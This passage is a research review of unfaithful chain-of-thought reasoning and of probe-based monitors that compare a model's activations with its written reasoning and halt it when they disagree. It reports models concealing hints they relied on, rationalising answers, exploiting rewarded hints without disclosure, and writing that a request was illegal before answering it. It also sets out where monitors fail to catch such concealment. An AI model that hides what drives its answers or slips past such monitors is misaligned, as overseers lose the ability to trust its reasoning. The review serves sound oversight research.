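# Stopping an AI Model When Its Internal Activity Contradicts Its Stated Reasoning

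## How a model's reasoning text can differ from its computation, and the proposal to stop it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking, called the chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Writing this text makes answers to hard questions more accurate. People also read it to find out why the model answered as it did, but it can mislead them because it sometimes omits or misstates what produced the answer. Researchers usually call this unfaithful reasoning.

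One proposed safeguard is a monitoring program that reads the numbers inside the model as it generates text, compares them with what the model has written, and stops or flags the output when the two disagree. Researchers have tested many parts of this idea, usually one at a time and often for some other purpose.

### How the text comes out of the computation

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers each layer produces for each token are called the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds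 it to the text, and repeats the process.

A model produces its chain of thought by this process, and each token becomes input for the tokens that follow. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers from the large AI companies and several research groups, explains that this makes the chain of thought part of the computation, and that the model can't solve hard problems without it. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token back in. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

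A model's reasoning text is an incomplete report of its computation. To produce each token, a large model computes thousands of numbers at each of dozens of layers, but it outputs only the token. Any computation that fits within those layers can affect the answer without appearing in the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish cases where a model needs to reason in writing from cases where it only tends to, and they trust the tendency much less. They warn that even on hard tasks, a model could write out only the harmless part of its reasoning.

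*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) puts the difference formally. Let X be the prompt, Z_T the written reasoning, Z_L the activations, and Y the property that a monitor is trying to predict, for instance whether the output is harmful. A text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the chain of thought and looks for problems, has X and Z_T to go on. An activation monitor has X, Z_T and Z_L. The paper bounds the gap between the best possible accuracy of each by the information about Y that Z_L holds beyond Z_T. If the activations hold nothing relevant that the text lacks, reading them gains nothing. (This is a result about ideal monitors, which never do worse for having more to look at. A real monitor is a small classifier with limited training data, and it can easily do worse.)

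### Evidence that the text leaves things out

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention the suggestion.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning to see how its answers changed. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. When they inserted a mistake partway through the reasoning, the tasks ranked in nearly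 the same order by how much the reasoning affected the answer. The model's answers depended on the text for some tasks and very little for others. Text that has little effect on the answer isn't necessarily false. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning which follows a settled conclusion can still describe it correctly.

The most quoted figures come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, who gave reasoning models what is now called a hint test. Anthropic compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. The researchers asked a question with and without a hint, confirmed that the model used the hint, and then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Some hints were bland, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and others were statements that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

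When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hints were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned them, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude to make more use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems raised the disclosure rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

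Chen and colleagues also built quizzes that rewarded a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The model learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the quizzes it mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the question is whether red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity raises the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint.

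These rates come from two models from early 2025, and other set-ups give different rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), found that in 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. Anthropic points out that multiple-choice questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar (2026) make this their main reply on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. They argue that unfaithfulness tends to show up on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the reasoning text, while the most worrying kinds of misbehaviour are hard. The evaluation group METR argues along similar lines in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which treats the text as a scratchpad rather than a narrative of the model's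 thinking.

That reply seems right for elaborate schemes such as a long cyberattack. It is weaker for shortcuts such as following a planted answer, which takes very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous actions will also take little reasoning.

Everyone in this debate wants to keep using the reasoning text. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. But that advantage may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English, that rewarding nice-looking reasoning could make the text a less accurate account of the model's reasoning, and that new designs could let models reason at length without words. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes the ability to monitor reasoning through text as fragile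 in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). These concerns have led to interest in a second source of evidence.

### What a probe computes, and how it goes wrong

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from them. The simplest version is a linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. With three activations (1.0, 0.4, 0.8), weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, w·h + b is 2.0 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.0, so the score is about 0.73. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

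The weights come from labelled examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes one way to get these examples, in which the model produces the same true sentence about blue whales twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to be dishonest. The words are the same, so any difference in the activations has to come from the instruction. Training finds a direction in the activations that separates the two conditions. On new text, the probe scores every token along that direction, averages the scores and compares the average with a threshold.

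Choosing the threshold means choosing which errors to accept. In an example with ten outputs, the probe gives the four bad ones scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the six acceptable ones scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags.

| Flag scores above | Bad outputs flagged | Acceptable outputs flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
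|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.28 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% |

AUROC summarizes the probe's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The ten cases make 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the bad case scores higher in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.875. Despite this fairly high AUROC, any threshold that catches every bad output also flags at least a third of the good ones. The base rate, which is the share of bad cases among everything the monitor reads, is also unusually high in this example, at four in ten.

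### The proposed loop

Put together, the proposal runs like this:

1. At each new token, or at the end of each sentence, the monitor copies the activations from one or more layers.
2. A probe turns them into a score for some property, such as "this answer depends on the hint".
3. A text monitor checks whether the reasoning so far acknowledges that property.
4. The monitor compares the two results.
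5. If they agree, generation continues. If they disagree, the monitor flags the output for review or stops it.

In the cancer question, the probe might give a high score for dependence on the hint by the third sentence, while the text monitor finds only arguments about fish. That mismatch would set off the alarm, possibly too early, because the model might still mention the hint in its tenth sentence. A monitor can catch a false statement as soon as the model writes it, but it can't confirm an omission until the reasoning ends.

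*Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the model and uses only text. It checks each reasoning step as soon as the model completes it, with the original problem and all the earlier steps as context. If the monitor judges a step faulty, it sends an interrupt signal that halts generation. The proposal would keep this setup but have the monitor examine the model's activations as well.

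Most existing probes lack step 4, the comparison. A probe for harmful answers raises the same alarm whether the model hides the harm or states it in the first line. That alarm can be a good reason to stop an output, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning text is faithful. A monitor that makes the comparison raises an alarm when the property is present in the activations and absent from the text. It could also check for the reverse, where the text cites a consideration that played no part in the computation.

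Two studies compare a model's stated reasoning with its activations, though neither uses the comparison to stop the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) extracts a model's stated reason for intervening in a conversation, then uses linear probes at several points in the reasoning to check it against the reason represented in the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns an activation into a passage in ordinary English. The tool was applied to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. The passages showed signs that the model took the task for a test 16% of the time, although the model never wrote this. On real conversations the figure was below 1%. The passages can be wrong. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. Anthropic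 has used it in audits before releasing a model.

### The case for reading activations

Cost is the plainest argument for a probe. The model has already computed the activations, and the probe only multiplies and adds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried linear probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, at virtually no extra computing cost. A text monitor is another language model that has to work through every word. (The full loop needs a text monitor as well, so it gives back some of this saving unless the probe runs first and calls the text monitor only when its score is high.)

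Supporters also want to act before the output is complete, without assuming that the reasoning text is truthful. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) comes closest to stating their case directly. Chan, Yong and Bach gave open-weight reasoning models harmful requests and tried to predict from the chain of thought whether the final response would be safe. These predictions were often wrong. One model's chain of thought included statements that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, but the model then answered. On one benchmark, a linear probe on the activations had an F1 score of 69, compared with 52 for the best text-based method. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the target cases and raises fewer false alarms.

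The probe's predictions also became reliable about halfway through the reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a probe to stop reasoning that is likely to lead to a harmful response.

These results support only part of the proposal, because the probe predicts harm but no step compares its prediction with the reasoning text. An F1 score of 50 before the first word of reasoning suggests that the probe gets much of its signal from the request itself. F1 was calculated with safe responses as the target class, so the scores don't give the recall on unsafe ones. The experiments tested only refusal of harmful requests, on models whose makers had fine-tuned them for mathematics without further safety training.

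The advantage of activations over text may not be general either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained activation and text classifiers on the same stretches of a DeepSeek model's reasoning about security vulnerabilities. The two performed comparably, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. If that is typical, a developer who can train a good text classifier might gain little from activations until the model's text reflects its computation less accurately.

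Developers already run probes on live traffic for other purposes. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 describes activation classifiers that can "intervene to stop unsafe answers during generation", which is the last step of the loop. These classifiers cover sensitive domains, and OpenAI has since named cyber abuse as a target. Google uses probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and Anthropic uses one to screen for jailbreaks. None of the three is known to have publicly reported stopping an output because its reasoning was unfaithful. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of four AI vendors, classifies activation-based monitoring of reasoning as research-stage.

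*Beyond Training* notes that OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text. Companies that keep their models' weights private also don't share activations. Only the developers of those models can compare the reasoning text with the activations, so independent researchers have to work with open-weight models.

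## Defining and labelling unfaithful reasoning

A probe learns to detect whatever its training labels mark. Researchers who study misleading reasoning text label at least four different things, and a probe trained to detect one of them may be useless for detecting another. The labelling method also matters, because some labels turn out to have little to do with the problem they are meant to mark.

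### Four targets

The most familiar kind of unfaithful reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers A to a multiple-choice question but switches to B when a tag in the prompt marks B as correct. A text monitor given the model's reasoning did not detect that the tag had changed the answer. Every sentence in such reasoning can be true, since the text can omit an influence without contradicting anything.

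Early commitment means that the model has settled on an answer internally before its written reasoning gets there. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls the result performative reasoning: the model is already strongly confident but keeps writing as though it were still working out the answer. This occurred mostly on questions that need recall and little reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often moves from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Early commitment is usually an omission too, since the text only leaves out how sure the model is. It becomes a contradiction if the text contains an expression of doubt that the activations don't show. Boppana and colleagues train a probe to predict the model's final answer from part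 of the reasoning, and measure how much earlier it can do this than a text monitor. They don't label any chain of thought as performative.

A statement that the model believes to be false is a plain contradiction. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call this a knowing falsehood, and one of their examples is a pair of models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, where only one of them is lying. (Their label applies to the model's response, and they treat the chain of thought as part of the context.)

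The remaining category is harmless-looking reasoning followed by a harmful answer. In the example from Chan and colleagues, a model wrote that a request was illegal and then answered it, so the answer contradicted the reasoning. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a prompt asks for fictional game content, the reasoning treats it as fiction and looks fairly benign, and the final response contains usable harmful recipes. The reasoning omits the harm but doesn't deny it. Chan and colleagues got their labels from automated judges that scored only the final response. They also cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from there, which gave them a separate label for each partial chain.

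### Labels from paired prompts

Labels for an omitted influence come from the hint test, which Mirtaheri and Belkin set out formally. Let h be the option the hint points to, ans₀ the model's answer without the hint, and ansₕ its answer with the hint.

| Category | Definition | Example with a hint for B |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | ans₀ ≠ h and ansₕ = h | A without the hint, B with it |
| Resistant | ans₀ ≠ h and ansₕ = ans₀ | A both times |
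| Aligned | ans₀ = h and ansₕ = h | B both times |

Occasionally a model switches to some other option, which the scheme does not cover. The hints took three forms: a remark that an expert favours the answer, an earlier reply planted in the conversation as if the model had written it, and a tag in the prompt's markup. Models followed the planted reply most often and the tag least often.

When the answer differs from the hint, the model clearly resisted the hint. Motivated and aligned cases are harder to separate, because both end in the hinted answer and the reasoning can look the same. They differ in what the model answered in another run, which is never available to a deployed monitor. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore used probes.

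Relying on one extra run is also a weakness. Mirtaheri and Belkin had their models always pick the most probable token, so each prompt had one answer, but models in everyday use sample their tokens and can answer differently each time. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used sampling to build a similar dataset of questions that a model got wrong on its own and right with a hint. When Llama 3.1 8B retried its questions without the hint, it solved 59%.

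Chance alone can produce a motivated label. Suppose a model picks B 40% of the time whether or not the prompt contains a hint for B. In 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of paired runs, it will answer something else without the hint and B with it. Running each prompt many times fixes this but takes far more compute. The aligned label can miss motivated reasoning, because a model may rely on the hint for an answer it would have reached anyway.

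None of these definitions mentions the reasoning text, so someone still has to decide whether the text acknowledges the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a keyword filter. The choice of method can change the result considerably. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same reasoning from 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A list of search patterns counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint, and the same list backed by a panel of language models counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

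The gap was widest for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. For these hints, the panel method counted 883 acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only 2 that the panel rejected. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. DeepSeek's R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. The 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for R1 came from a different prompt and model version. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the data, describes the ranking of models as stable across classifiers. This seems overstated, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

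Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling these omissions unfaithful at all. Since reasoning text is always an incomplete report, they argue, a missing hint may be just one more thing it had no room for. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one in k mentions the hint. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached about 0.9 at k = 16 with Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 0.5 with two small Llama models, and it barely rose in any of the three when the hint sat in markup or formatting. (Their automated judge of mentions had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so the exact figures are shaky.)

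Their distinction matters less for a monitor than for a theory of explanation. If an answer depends on a planted hint and the text shown to the user omits it, that text misleads the user, even if fifteen other samples would have disclosed the hint.

### Labels from human readers

Paired prompts only work for influences that researchers plant themselves. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no planted influences. Two experts judged each of more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. They worked separately at first, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. Agreement would probably be lower between two readers who never conferred and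 had to label the difficult cases too.

The experts sorted unfaithful chains into two kinds. About 42% were post-hoc reasoning, in which the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. About 58% were spurious chains, in which the steps look coherent but don't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithful reasoning was a skipped step.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning, so their experts labelled signs visible in the text. This seriously limits the labels' use for training an activation monitor, because a fluent chain of thought that completely hid what drove the answer would be labelled "faithful", and the monitor is meant to catch that case. The experts could also label reasoning "unfaithful" when the model had skipped a step through sloppiness and nothing was hidden.

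### Labels from instructions

The easiest way to get many examples of unfaithful reasoning is to instruct a model to write them. Angdembay and colleagues gave models mathematics problems and told them either to solve the problem step by step or to write convincing reasoning that leads to the correct answer, which was supplied. The researchers kept genuine solutions only if they were correct, so that both kinds of reasoning ended in the right answer, and they removed the instruction before they read the activations. Probes could tell the two kinds apart to some degree in all seven models tested, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81 on held-out examples. AUROCs were lowest for models trained to imitate a reasoning model's output.

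The model conceals nothing in these examples. It argues a case because the prompt openly instructs it to, and its internal state may be that of a model following such an instruction.

### Testing the labels against each other

Angdembay and colleagues checked both the detectors and the artificial examples against the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. The public release they used has 1,303 fully labelled chains.

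| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Of the 340 unfaithful chains, 233 led to wrong answers, which is 69%. (The figure depends on the version of the dataset. By the counts in the benchmark's own paper, it is about 52%.)

With labels this lopsided, a detector can score well just by noticing mistakes. Someone who holds the answer key and flags every wrong answer gets an AUROC of 0.696 without reading any reasoning. None of the purpose-built metrics that Angdembay and colleagues tested scored higher. One of these metrics deletes the reasoning steps one at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer moves:

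score = (1/T) Σᵢ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i)|

Here T is the number of steps and a is the model's final answer. A high score should mean that the answer depends on the reasoning, and so that the reasoning is faithful. But the metric's AUROC against the human labels was 0.349, which is worse than guessing, and inverting the score raises that only to 0.651. This is probably because a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has built a justification around a given answer can't. The metric is based on tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Using it to label training data for a probe would teach the probe something close to the opposite of what human readers mean by unfaithful.

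Only a prompted language model did better than the answer key. GPT-4o-mini, which saw the question and the full response but not the correct answer, scored 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The better metrics scored 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers, but none of them was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful chains are.

Angdembay and colleagues fed finished chains of thought back through the two models with public weights and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe separated unfaithful mistakes from honest ones with an AUROC of about 0.67. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they found no significant signal on wrong answers, but a probe reached 0.70 on right ones. Llama's right answers included only 26 unfaithful chains, too few to tell whether a probe would work there. Probes trained on wrong answers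 failed on right answers, and vice versa, so a developer might need a separate probe for each.

An AUROC of 0.67 is too low to justify stopping an output. The probe's scores had almost no correlation with the judge's, though, which seems more promising. Averaging the two on Llama's wrong answers raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. This suggests that the activations held evidence the judge hadn't detected in the text. But the result comes from 144 chains of one small model, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.19.

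The annotators plausibly knew which answers were wrong, and this may have shaped their labels. Angdembay and colleagues concede that this objection applies to the 69% figure, but it doesn't explain the probe result, because that probe compared wrong answers only with other wrong answers.

The transfer tests matter most to anyone building a monitor. Llama probes trained on instructed rationalisations scored 0.431 on the human-labelled wrong answers and 0.557 on the human-labelled right answers, averaged over layers. Neither score is reliably better than guessing. A developer who trained a probe on such examples would see respectable scores on more examples of the same kind, but the probe would be almost useless for detecting the reasoning that human readers call unfaithful.

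In Llama, probes trained on answers that flipped after a hint did transfer to the wrong answers, scoring 0.616 (p = 0.017). A control probe given only the questions scored 0.413, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the transfer. In Qwen, probes trained on mathematics hints failed to transfer, and those trained on logic puzzle hints reached only 0.553. Hints are the better source of training data, but what they produce is only weakly linked to what human readers object to.

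### Hidden computation or gradual bias

A monitor that looks for divergence assumes that the model computes its answer in one process and writes a misleading justification in another. If a hint worked this way, a model that read the justification without the hint would have little reason to accept it, at least until the text stated the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) reports almost exactly this test.

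In one experiment, researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. For each of these questions, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt that had no hint, let the model continue 100 times and counted the hinted answers. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

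The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The model without the hint continued the borrowed reasoning instead of immediately rejecting it as flawed, and the more of that reasoning it was given, the more often it answered B. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and argue that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

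A similar pattern appeared when nobody had planted an answer. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés differed only in names that suggested ethnicity and gender. Reasoning in this kind of test almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, yet the names changed which remarks the model made about the candidate. On average, the presence or absence of those remarks accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names, although the effect was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

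The hint experiment used one model, on questions chosen because the hint worked, with one hand-picked chain of thought for each. It also doesn't measure how much of the hint's effect bypasses the written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured this by swapping reasoning between prompts with and without the hint. The direct effect is the rise in the hinted answer's probability when they add the hint to the prompt but keep the reasoning written without it. The indirect effect is the rise when they leave the hint out of the prompt but use the reasoning written with it. If the probability is 0.20 with neither, 0.35 with only the hint and 0.40 with only the hinted reasoning, the direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.20.

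With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models and often about as large as the direct effect, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The direct effect generally dominated when the hint was a tag in the markup, while the indirect effect dominated when black squares marked the favoured options. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written under a markup hint even made the hinted answer slightly less likely, so the hint must have influenced the answer by another route. Both accounts are therefore right some of the time, and the balance depends on the model and the hint.

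A divergence monitor is most likely to work when a hint acts directly on the answer, because the text and the answer then have different causes. When a hint works through the text, the activations and the text may never visibly diverge. The model could have written each sentence without the hint, and the conclusion it is heading for internally shifts towards B along with the written argument. Macar and colleagues warn that it may be hard to pinpoint a single lie in such reasoning.

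The monitor could still check whether the model is using the hint and compare that with whether the text mentions it. But if the hint affects each sentence only slightly, the monitor may have to combine evidence from many sentences before it can raise an alarm. By then the text contains biased sentences, and the transplant experiment shows that these make the model more likely to give the hinted answer even after the hint is removed. Deleting the hint would therefore not be enough, and the model would have to restart its reasoning.

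## Detecting an influence that the reasoning leaves out

A model that follows a hint without mentioning it still has to process the hint, so its activations should contain some trace of it. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether a probe could find that trace in a single run. The probe had to distinguish motivated answers, which the hint had changed, from aligned ones, which the model would have given anyway.

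### Training the probes

Mirtaheri and Belkin used three small open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and AQuA (algebra word problems). Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. On a four-option question, three of the four hints therefore pointed away from the model's own answer. They repeated this with the expert's opinion, the planted reply and the tag. No test question appeared in the training data in any form.

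The researchers recorded activations just before the first token of reasoning and at its last token, before the final answer. They discarded any run whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the remaining cases left the hint out. They didn't apply this filter to runs with the planted reply, so the reasoning in some of those runs may openly refer to it.

A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight. Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a more flexible kind called a Recursive Feature Machine, which compares a new list of activations with the lists it was trained on. The similarity between two lists x and x′ is

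K(x, x′) = exp(−(1/L) · √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)))

The square root is a distance between the two lists. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and L sets how slowly the similarity falls as the distance grows. Suppose two lists differ by 3 in one direction and by 4 in another, and L is 10. If M weights both directions equally, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the similarity is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If only the first direction matters, M can give the second no weight, which makes the distance 3 and the similarity about 0.74.

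The probe's score is a weighted sum of the new list's similarities to all the training lists. Training sets the weights so that the score is near 1 for motivated cases and near 0 for the others. The method then calculates which changes in the activations would move the score most, averages this over the training examples, and uses the result as the new M. After ten rounds, M stretches the directions that help predict the label and shrinks the rest.

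This method usually worked better than a linear probe, especially before the reasoning began, but linear probes were better for Llama at the end of the reasoning. Each score requires many comparisons with training examples, but that takes much less computation than generating a token with an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Results before and after the reasoning

The text monitor in these experiments was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave it the whole exchange, told it how they had inserted the hint and which option the hint favoured, and asked whether the tested model would probably have answered differently without the hint. In the example where a tag moves Qwen3-8B's answer from A to B, GPT-5-nano missed the tag's influence, while the probe scored the case 0.954.

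They picked that example to show the probe succeeding where the text monitor fails. The overall results are more mixed:

| Probe reads activations | Motivated answers compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | All other hinted cases | AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Before the reasoning | Aligned answers only | About as good as GPT-5-nano with the full text |
| After the reasoning | Aligned answers only | Better than GPT-5-nano, by a smaller margin for Llama |

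The last comparison is the most relevant to stopping an output. Mirtaheri and Belkin report its results only as points on graphs, and describe the probe's AUROC as "well above" the monitor's for Qwen and Gemma. The probes did better as they read deeper layers, averaged over question sets and hints.

A probe can partly predict which cases are motivated before the model has written a word, but the prediction is too weak to justify blocking an output. If the scores of the motivated cases and of the others follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the others would catch about 36% of the motivated cases at an AUROC of 0.82, and about 14% at 0.65. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest using the probe instead as a low-compute check before the model generates a rationalisation.

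Predicting the answer itself is easier. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning and predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Recognising a motivated answer also requires some sign of what the model would have answered without the hint.

The probe may instead be detecting uncertainty, since a hint is most likely to change an answer the model was unsure of. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues ran into this problem in one of the tasks they built to test methods that analyse chains of thought. The method had to tell whether a model had agreed with a user's opinion because the user stated it. A baseline that measured only how undecided the model was between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.83. A probe that relied on uncertainty could do well in a hint test and then flag honest answers to hard questions. Mirtaheri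 and Belkin leave open which features their probes use.

### When a monitor should look

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the option the hint pointed to, whether or not the model followed the hint. At the last token of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma. The probes for Llama were less accurate but still well above chance.

For Qwen on MMLU with the expert's opinion as the hint, this accuracy at layer 20 was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell towards 25% in the middle, which is chance for four options, and rose back to 95% near the end.

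The hint is still in the prompt, so the model can use it at any token. But the probe can't detect the hint in the activations at the middle tokens, perhaps because they mostly represent the content of the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin think that the model uses the hint again as it approaches its answer.

Some of the rise in accuracy may occur because the probe detects the answer the model is about to give, which is the hinted option whenever the model follows the hint. But this can't explain the whole rise, because the final accuracy stayed high even when the model's answer went against the hint.

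The U shape suggests that a monitor should read the activations right after the prompt and again right before the answer. Averaging the scores over every token would dilute those two readings with many that contain little information about the hint. Stopping the model after the early reading can save the compute it would use for reasoning, but that reading only predicts what the model will do. By the late reading, the model has already used that compute, but the software can still withhold the answer from the user.

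Mirtaheri and Belkin measured position as a fraction of the finished chain of thought. The chain's length is unknown while the model is still reasoning, so a live monitor has to wait for the token that closes the reasoning before it can take the late reading. The curve also tracks which option the hint favoured, not whether the model relied on the hint, which they measured only at the two ends of the chain. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier study of Qwen2.5-7B, likewise used activations early in the reasoning to predict whether the model would follow the hint, and activations at the end to judge whether the answer had depended on it.

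It is still unclear what carries the hint's effect through the middle of the reasoning. Something there must, because when Macar and colleagues copied reasoning produced with a hint into prompts without it, the effect built up sentence by sentence. The text itself may carry it, since once the written argument favours B, the model can continue it without drawing on the hint again. If so, a monitor that reads only the middle tokens might find neither a readable hint in the activations nor any mention of one in the text.

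### Evidence from altered news articles

A model that forecasts events from news reports is subject to influences that are more natural than a planted hint. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. The model receives a question and several retrieved articles in its prompt, writes out its reasoning, and then gives an answer and its estimated probability that the answer is right.

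They trained their probe to predict whether the answer would be correct, without giving it any labels for faithfulness. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.747. They then altered the prompts in 1,792 cases, removing one real article in 1,303 and adding a misleading article written by Claude in the other 489. In each case, they compared the change in the model's stated probability with the change in the probe's estimate.

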